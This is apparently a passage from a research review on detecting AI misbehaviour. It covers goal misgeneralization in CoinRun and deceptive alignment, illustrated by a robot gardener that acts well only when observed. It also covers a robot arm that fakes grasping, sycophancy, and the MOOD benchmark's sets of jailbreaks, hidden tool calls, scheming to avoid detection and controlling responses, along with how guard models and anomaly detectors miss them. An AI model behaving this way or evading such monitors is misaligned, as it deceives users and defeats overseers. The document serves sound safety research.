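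The agent does make one kind of prediction, an estimate of future reward called the value. Its training method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a "critic" to make this estimate and an "actor" to choose actions. If the critic predicts a reward at the end wall and none comes, its prediction error should be large. But by then the agent has already passed the coin, and computing the error requires the true reward, which is often unavailable after training.

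The value estimate did not indicate the misbehaviour. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

They also replaced the end wall with one the agent could walk through. The value peaked just before the wall, so an agent following the critic would have stayed there or come back, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases. The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to value the wall. A detector could look for falling value, but the value would again fall after the agent had passed the coin.

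The remaining signal is the agent's confidence in its actions, which researchers have tested by letting uncertain agents ask for help.

### Agents that ask for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one CoinRun agent with the coin at the end of each level and an "expert" agent with the coin in random places. They ran the first agent on 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. Whenever its uncertainty crossed a threshold, the expert chose the next action. They tried five measures of uncertainty, including entropy, the highest probability and the highest logit.

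All five methods of deciding when to ask for help did better than no help, with no significant difference between them. But asking at random moments did significantly better than any of the five, so the improvement came from the expert's skill, and the agent's uncertainty was a worse guide than chance to when to ask. The agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after missing the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did better because more of them came early in the level.

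Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the agent's scores in training. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asked the expert for help on about 20% of steps in the test levels too, and the same pattern held for other percentiles. Overall, the agent was about as confident with the coin in the wrong place as in training, although the expert's help also affected which situations it reached.

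They also tried Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar observations close to a central point and flags any observation that lands far from it. It did better with the agent's internal features than with raw images, but even then it did only about as well as asking at random.

To see how much better an agent could do, they trained two policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Developers wouldn't normally have these levels. One policy saw the raw image and the other saw only the first agent's internal features. The table shows how often each asked for help.

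| Input to the policy | Coin visible | No coin visible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both policies far outperformed every other method, and even the expert playing alone. The first consistently requested help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The second requested help near ledges, wherever the coin was, which worked because many of the coins were on ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin, because training never required it to.

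That conclusion fits the critic's lack of response to the coin, but the evidence is indirect. The second policy might not have used information about the coin because asking near ledges worked well enough. Training a probe to find the coin from the agent's features would be a more direct test. If the conclusion is right, no score computed from those features could flag a misplaced coin.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, with 23 methods in 19 environments ranging from grid puzzles to simulated robots. Most of the environments tested whether an agent could cope with changed tasks rather than whether it had learned the wrong goal. No method performed best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, at a tuned rate, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple scores based on logits significantly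 outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments.

Danesh and colleagues also trained policies with access to the test tasks. In 15 environments, these policies did better when they had the raw observations than when they had only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. They infer that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't develop useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty.

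Language-model agents can follow an instruction to stop when they are unsure. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave this instruction to 12 models in simulated tasks. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. This is a good trade-off, but the instruction would not stop an agent that confidently pursues the wrong goal.

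Models also have trouble knowing what to ask. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested four leading language models on 43 planning tasks with missing information, such as scheduling drivers. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32–41% of similarly worded facts that would not. After an incorrect plan, 43% of human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it.

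Training can improve this skill. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides three to five gaps in each programming or database task and penalises unnecessary questions. Reinforcement learning on the benchmark's score made models ask better questions and complete more tasks. But in both benchmarks the model lacks facts about a task, whereas the CoinRun agent had the wrong goal.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help and whose mistakes can be irreparable. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances in each round, so a 99.9% chance per round leaves only a 37% chance over 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either ask the mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class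 that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are recoverable, the agent can ask less and less often and still do almost as well as the mentor.

### Confusion and deception

The CoinRun agent isn't hiding anything, but a deceptive agent could fail in similar ways. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) illustrates the difference with two robot gardeners whose owners want native plants in a natural style.

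Alpha has acquired the wrong idea of beauty. It plants imported tulips in hexagons and proudly explains why. Beta understands what its owner wants, but its goal is to minimise its own effort. It plants native flowers when the owner visits and replaces them with grass afterwards. Young calls Alpha's failure goal drift, or confusion, and calls Beta's failure deceptive alignment.

Let *G* be the goal the human intended, *A* the agent's actual goal, *B* its behaviour, and *O* whether someone is observing it (1 if so, 0 if not). Mutual information, I, is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In goal drift, the agent's goal reveals little about the intended one:

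I(*G*; *A*) ≪ H(*G*),

where H(*G*) is the entropy of the intended goal. The agent's behaviour still reflects its own goal, whether or not anyone is watching. In deceptive alignment, behaviour reflects the agent's goal much less under observation:

I(*A*; *B* | *O* = 1) ≪ I(*A*; *B* | *O* = 0).

Deception should also make behaviour depend on observation, given the agent's goal, so that I(*B*; *O* | *A*) is high. If the owner is present half the time, and Beta always shows flowers when the owner is there and grass otherwise, this quantity is 1 bit. It is 0 for Alpha, which always plants tulips.

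The two failures need different remedies. Young suggests clearer communication or more varied training data for Alpha, and unpredictable or continuous monitoring for Beta. But an owner who sees only what happens during visits may not be able to tell which failure occurred.

The formulas are hard to apply to a real system. Nobody can observe *A* directly. Most of the formulas also make sense only across many possible agents, because a single agent with one fixed goal has no mutual information between its goal and anything else. Developers could still test whether one agent behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. A difference wouldn't prove deception, because the agent might have a harmless reason for it, just as a considerate gardener might stop mowing during visits.

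"Confusion" here doesn't mean uncertainty. Alpha can be completely confident about its tulips, and Beta about how to fool its owner. Neither definition involves surprise, so a low surprise score doesn't rule out either failure. Beta might also have an incentive to misreport its uncertainty, as discussed in "Why a model's report of its own surprise is weak evidence".

### Familiar misbehaviour and uncertain values

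Bad behaviour can also be what a model learned to produce in training. Young gives the example of sycophancy, where a language model agrees with a user's mistaken beliefs. Training on human ratings may have taught the model to favour agreement over accuracy. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to a flattering reply and 0.1 to an honest correction. The flattery then has a surprise of 0.11 nats and the correction 2.3, so a filter for surprising outputs would flag the correction.

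A model can also be certain about what it will observe but uncertain about what people value. Alpha might predict exactly how a bed of tulips will look next spring but be unable to predict whether the garden's owner would like it. The next photograph of the garden will show whether the tulips look as predicted, but not what the owner prefers.

An ensemble's disagreement doesn't measure this uncertainty either, because it misses errors that every member shares. If raters judged every garden from a flattering photograph, all the models trained on their ratings would learn the same mistake.

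People can also deliberately construct inputs that look ordinary to a surprise-based filter but still cause bad behaviour.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano proposed in 2022, is meant to check whether a model produced an output for its usual reasons. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman (2023) motivates it with a robot arm that OpenAI trained to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Grasping the ball and appearing to grasp it can both earn a high reward, but the computations behind them are probably different.

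The method needs a trusted set of inputs on which the model does what its developers want. When a new input gets a high reward, the method checks whether the reasons for the high reward on the trusted set also apply to the new input. If they don't, it flags the output for investigation, even if the input looks ordinary and the model is confident.

A simple version measures how far the model's activations on the new input lie from those on the trusted set. Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, sees two problems with this method. It gives equal weight to every direction in activation space, although some affect behaviour much more than others. It may also miss anomalies that depend on a complicated combination of activations, such as the product of three of them.

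His group planned to find a formal explanation of why the model does well on the trusted set, then use the features in that explanation to predict the model's reward on the new input. If the features don't predict the high reward, the model must have earned it some other way. This was a research plan with many acknowledged challenges, not a working detector.

### EleutherAI's tests

Working for EleutherAI, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob.

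The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with 12 new names from each group. A good detector therefore had to flag the faulty rule without flagging correct reasoning about harder questions. Online detectors used only the trusted set, while offline detectors could also use the unlabelled test data.

The best online detectors had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The best offline detectors reached 0.94 and 0.79. One online detector for Mistral measured uncertainty by how much the model's answer shifted when the prompt also suggested that the answer was no. Its AUROC was 0.506, about chance. In this test, comparing the model's internal state with trusted examples detected a change in behaviour that this measure of uncertainty missed.

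The best offline detector on Mistral also had an AUROC of 0.926 on questions where the faulty rule and the correct method gave the same answer. Checking the answers alone could not have distinguished the two methods on these questions.

Averages hide large differences between tasks, however. The table shows the AUROC for some of them, averaged over detectors.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
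| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Some of the poor results arose because Llama did not learn to behave differently for the two groups of names on the science and sentence tasks, which left no difference to detect. But detection also failed on the city population and sentiment tasks, where Llama did learn to behave differently.

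Over 99% of the easy science questions had "true" as the right answer, and over 99% of the hard ones had "false". The test data therefore differed from the trusted set in a way unrelated to the faulty rule. A detector that measures distance from trusted examples can flag such a harmless shift as an anomaly.

Ordinary OOD detection may also explain some of the good results. In an earlier version, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every anomalous one used Bob, so a detector could succeed just by flagging a new name. EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for that version. With the larger groups of names, detection got worse or did not improve on all but one task.

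Using several detectors together may not help much. Most activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks, and their scores correlated at 0.97 or higher. Detectors based on how much each part of the network contributed to the answer were more independent, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve detection.

EleutherAI also tried to detect images altered to fool a classifier by measuring how far the classifier's activations were from familiar ones. The AUROC was about 0.8 for a standard classifier, but no better than chance for one trained to resist such images.

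If the trusted set contains flattery that nobody noticed, the detector will accept flattery as one of the model's usual reasons for a high rating. Johnston and colleagues studied simple tasks with simple triggers, and their models followed faulty rules rather than trying to deceive anyone. They conclude that these methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and more realistic tests. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of their two models. They could not tell from two models whether this was a general trend, and earlier work by Bai and colleagues had found that anomalies were easier to detect in larger models.

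## A side-by-side test on language-model failures

Companies that run chatbots often add a guard model, a second language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. A guard model may miss kinds of misbehaviour its training examples don't cover, and an OOD detector might catch some of these because they look unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues tested this idea with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), computing several of the scores from earlier sections on the same conversations.

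### A training set with deliberate gaps

Existing guard models are hard to test on unforeseen failures because their huge safety training datasets may already cover any failure a researcher thinks of. Scores on public tests can also mislead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tested ten guard models, reports a gap of 57.2 percentage points between scores on public benchmark prompts and scores on new ones.

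Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors and left certain known failures out of the training data. The guard model's training set has about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. A language model wrote the responses with a chosen level of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful they were. The test sets cover seven kinds of failure that the training set excludes:

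- **Jailbreaks:** the user gets around the assistant's safety training, for example by writing a harmful request in a simple cipher.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends to use a tool that it doesn't have, or claims that a failed function call succeeded.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly takes an action, such as emailing the user's data to a third party.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
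- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning describes a harmful plan and how to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling:** the assistant steers the user into harmful behaviour.

The first four sets use prompts unlike those in training, while the other three use prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and only their responses are unfamiliar.

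To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues used a language model as a judge to search samples of the training data for the property that defines each test set. The judge usually found matches in less than 1% of conversations, and they attribute most of these to its mistakes. The highest figure was 7.8%, for controlling responses. The guard model alone caught 82.7% of the controlling conversations, so this set may be less out-of-distribution than the others.

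### How the scores combine

The guard model gives each conversation a score for how unsafe it looks. Feng and colleagues compared it with four other monitors:

- An ensemble of five guard models, which uses the highest of their five scores.
- The perplexity of a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations.
- The Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's activations on the new conversation and its activations on safe training conversations.
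- A prompted uncertainty score, for which a model trained only to follow instructions estimates how certain it is about whether the conversation is aligned.

They combined the guard model with an OOD detector by adding the scores:

S_combined(*x*) = S_guard(*x*) + λ S_OOD(*x*).

The weight λ is needed because Mahalanobis distances typically range from 50 to 100, while the guard model's scores are much smaller. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the guard model gives two conversations a score of −1. If their distances are 60 and 95, their combined scores are 5 and 8.5. A threshold of 7 would flag only the second, although the guard model rates both as equally safe.

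Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They set every threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. Neither choice used out-of-distribution data, which a developer wouldn't have for an unforeseen failure.

### Recall by type of failure

The table shows recall for monitors built from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

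| Test set | Guard model | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both | Prompted uncertainty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 32.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 21.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 7.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
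| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 2.9% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 11.1% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 4.6% |
| Reported average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 10.3% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 7.1% |

The reported averages include the familiar unsafe conversations as an eighth test set. The last row leaves them out, which lowers the best combination's recall from 45.7% to 39.2% but raises its improvement over the guard model from 6.9 to 7.9 percentage points.

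The guard ensemble had a reported average of 37.1%, slightly worse than a single guard model, because its members' scores were highly correlated. Adding prompted uncertainty to the guard model raised the average to 41.2%, even though prompted uncertainty did poorly alone.

Feng and colleagues repeated the test with two other sizes of Gemma and three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Adding both OOD detectors raised the reported average by 5 to 8 points for five of the six models. It rose by only 0.4 points for the largest Gemma model, and the researchers suspect they trained that model with unsuitable settings. The smallest Qwen model with both detectors scored 36.7%, just above the 36.0% of a guard model with about 20 times as many parameters.

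Prompted uncertainty was much less consistent. Its average recall was 25.0% for the largest Qwen model, 0.7% for the smallest Gemma model and exactly zero for three others. The threshold may partly explain the zeros. If a model gives its most suspicious score to more than 1% of familiar safe conversations, the threshold must be set at that score, and no conversation can score above it.

### Why the detectors help with some failures and not others

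Perplexity helped with sycophancy because flattering language makes many tokens in a response more surprising. In a conversation with a deceptive function call, only a few tokens are unusual, and averaging dilutes their effect. Adding perplexity lowered recall on both tool-use sets. Function calls follow a rigid, predictable format, so their low entropy may also have made these conversations look familiar.

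The guard model fails on tool use, possibly because it learned from its training data to treat function calls as safe in general. In Feng and colleagues' example, function calls in the training data always succeed and have the label "safe".

The paper explains the results for Mahalanobis distance with a two-dimensional plot of a Qwen guard model's activations. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay near this line, while tool use and insecure code were further away. Adding Mahalanobis distance produced the largest relative gains on the sets furthest from the line.

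Relative gains can be misleading when recall starts near zero. On insecure code, the same Qwen monitor's recall rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain. Its largest absolute gains were 22 percentage points on jailbreaks and 19 on scheming. The plot may explain which conversations look unusual to the guard model, but most insecure code did not exceed the threshold even though it looked unusual on average.

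Together, the guard model and Mahalanobis distance had an average recall of 44.8% when the distance was computed from the trained guard model's activations, compared with 39.4% when it was computed from those of the original pretrained Gemma model. The guard model had learned to separate safe from unsafe conversations, so distance computed from its activations reflects some information about safety as well as familiarity.

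### More varied training data as an alternative

Developers could instead train the guard model on more kinds of failure. For each test set, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six test sets. With Gemma 2 9B, recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool calls, but reached only 1.9% on insecure code.

Across the seven sets, these guard models averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both OOD detectors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors because some test sets resemble each other. For instance, a guard model trained on one kind of tool deception has an advantage in detecting the other.

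To measure how much of the gain came from such similarities, the researchers also trained separate guard models, each on one extra set, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. On most sets, this did about as well as one guard model trained on all six extra sets. They conclude that variety in the training data doesn't reliably improve generalisation.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic. The six separate guard models each have a 1% false positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations. The single guard model matched them on most sets while flagging only 1%. But it failed almost completely on insecure code, which supports the view that variety alone isn't enough.

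### Harmless conversations that look unfamiliar

An OOD detector can also flag conversations that are unfamiliar but harmless. MOOD measures this with 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, using the same thresholds as before.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard + prompted uncertainty | 1.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% |
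| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard + perplexity + Mahalanobis | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

Mahalanobis distance gave the largest improvement of any single detector but also made the monitor flag almost every Swahili conversation. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's reference data reduced the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering average recall on the failures. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can easily remove false alarms this way once they have confirmed the conversations are harmless.

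Developers can apply the remedy only after someone has noticed the false alarms, and they would have to repeat it for each new language or topic. It could also teach the detector to accept harmful Swahili conversations. MOOD doesn't test this, because all its Swahili conversations are safe. The guard model's perfect score also doesn't show that it understands Swahili, since a model that called every Swahili conversation safe would get the same score.

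### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, 100 of which contain an unforeseen failure. A monitor with 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 45 of the failures and flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one in 200 of its alarms would be correct.

This calculation assumes that the harmless conversations are all familiar. If 1% of them resembled the Swahili set, the guard model with Mahalanobis distance would flag about 9,800 of them, nearly doubling the number of false alarms.

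A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also removes most of the benefit of OOD detection. At a 0.5% false positive rate, the guard model alone had an average recall of 33.7%, and adding both detectors raised it to only 35.5%. At 2%, recall was 44.1% for the guard model alone and 56.3% with Mahalanobis distance. These figures are somewhat imprecise, since 0.5% of the 2,160 familiar safe conversations is only about 11.

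Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking 10,000 harmless conversations would annoy many users, while running a slower automated check on them might cost little. Feng and colleagues argue that extra false alarms may be worth accepting to catch catastrophic failures.

### Whose surprise MOOD measures

All of these scores come from models other than the assistant that wrote the responses. The perplexity comes from a separate language model trained on safe conversations, and the Mahalanobis distance comes from the guard model. A sycophantic assistant might give its own flattery a high probability even when a model trained only on safe conversations gives it a low one. MOOD therefore provides no evidence about whether the assistant's own loss rises when it misbehaves.

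The prompted score comes from asking a model how certain it is about a conversation's alignment. This doesn't measure unfamiliarity directly either, because a model could be certain that a very unusual conversation is harmless. The score's low recall is therefore weak evidence about how well a model would answer if asked whether it had seen similar conversations before.

The scheming set may also be easier to detect than real scheming in one respect, because the assistant writes its harmful plan in reasoning that the monitor can read. The best combination still missed almost half of these conversations.

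### Detectors fitted only to safe prompts

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, make a stronger claim for OOD detection. They argue that harmful prompts have to depart from normal language use, so a detector can find them after learning only what safe prompts look like. Their detector, T3, works as follows:

1. Three embedding models turn each text into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
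2. For each embedding model, four measures compare the text's position with those of safe prompts. One of them checks whether it falls within the region that the safe prompts cover.
3. A statistical model learns which combinations of these 12 numbers are typical of safe prompts.
4. The detector flags texts whose numbers are atypical.

The reference data contained about 40,000 safe prompts. The table shows results for one of the two versions of T3. The false positive rate here is the share of safe prompts the detector flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, which reverses the definition of FPR@95 in the first section.

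| Harmful texts | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% |

DuoGuard, a guard model trained on harmful examples, had AUROCs of 0.85 on BeaverTails and 0.84 on XSTest. On those two benchmarks, training on harmful prompts was more useful than training on safe ones.

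The best results may partly reflect differences in style. Ganguly and colleagues took the harmful texts from each benchmark and the safe ones from their own collection, so a detector could do well on OffensEval just by distinguishing social media posts from chatbot instructions. Their multilingual tests have the same problem. T3, trained only on safe English text, had an AUROC of about 0.98 in each of 14 languages on one benchmark. A detector that flagged all non-English text could also score well in 13 of those languages, but it would wrongly flag MOOD's harmless Swahili.

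One result counts against this explanation. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on a jailbreak method that disguises harmful requests as innocent questions from a student. This would be impressive if T3 detected the harmful intent, but it may have detected the disguise instead, since these questions share a distinctive style.

T3 and all the other methods did no better than chance at separating preferred from rejected responses in HH-RLHF, the dataset that supplied MOOD's prompts. Ganguly and colleagues explain that even the preferred responses contain toxic language, and that the two kinds often differ by only a few words. They suggest using T3 to screen for unusual text and a model that can reason about intent to handle the difficult cases.

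### Adding harmful examples to the reference data

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) measured how much unfamiliar but harmless inputs can degrade such detectors. It tested JailDAM, a detector trained only on harmless inputs to catch jailbreaks of models that read both text and images. On the original test, JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.913, and 95% of its alarms were correct. Adding harmless data of unfamiliar kinds, such as questions about medical images, lowered the AUROC to 0.706 and the share of correct alarms to 57%. Recall fell only from 98% to 95%, so the main problem was false alarms.

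The proposed remedy measures an input's distance to harmless examples and subtracts its distance to harmful ones. This approximates a likelihood ratio between the two kinds of input. An unfamiliar medical question may be far from both, and then the distances largely cancel.

On a harder benchmark with equal numbers of harmless and harmful inputs, giving JailDAM a second model trained on harmful examples raised its AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. A version based on Mahalanobis distance, using activations from the monitored model, reached 0.986. But at the threshold the researchers chose, the lowest average false positive rate of any version was 10.1%, or about 100,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. The paper notes that developers could set a stricter threshold.

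The harmful reference examples also have to resemble the attack. The new detectors missed jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation until the researchers added examples of them. Adding only 5 to 10 examples greatly improved detection.

### Updating a monitor and predicting its mistakes

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a fixed jailbreak classifier eventually becomes ineffective as attacks change. Its main remedy is to retrain the classifier regularly on the classifier's own high-confidence predictions. This suits gradual change, but if the classifier is confidently wrong about a new attack, retraining could reinforce the error. The paper therefore adds a second monitor to detect sudden changes, although this monitor was less accurate than the retrained classifier on familiar data.

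*CorrectGuard* (2026) trains or prompts separate models to predict when a guard model's answer is wrong, the target Guérin and colleagues preferred to detecting unfamiliar inputs. It then tests these models on datasets they have not seen. The methods that learn from examples in the prompt were the most consistent. They predicted whether the guard model was right with accuracy 10 to 26 percentage points higher than a baseline that always counts the guard model as right. Two of these three methods beat the baseline on 11 of 13 unseen datasets. The benefit generally shrank as the guard model became more accurate, which is partly unavoidable because the baseline becomes more accurate too.
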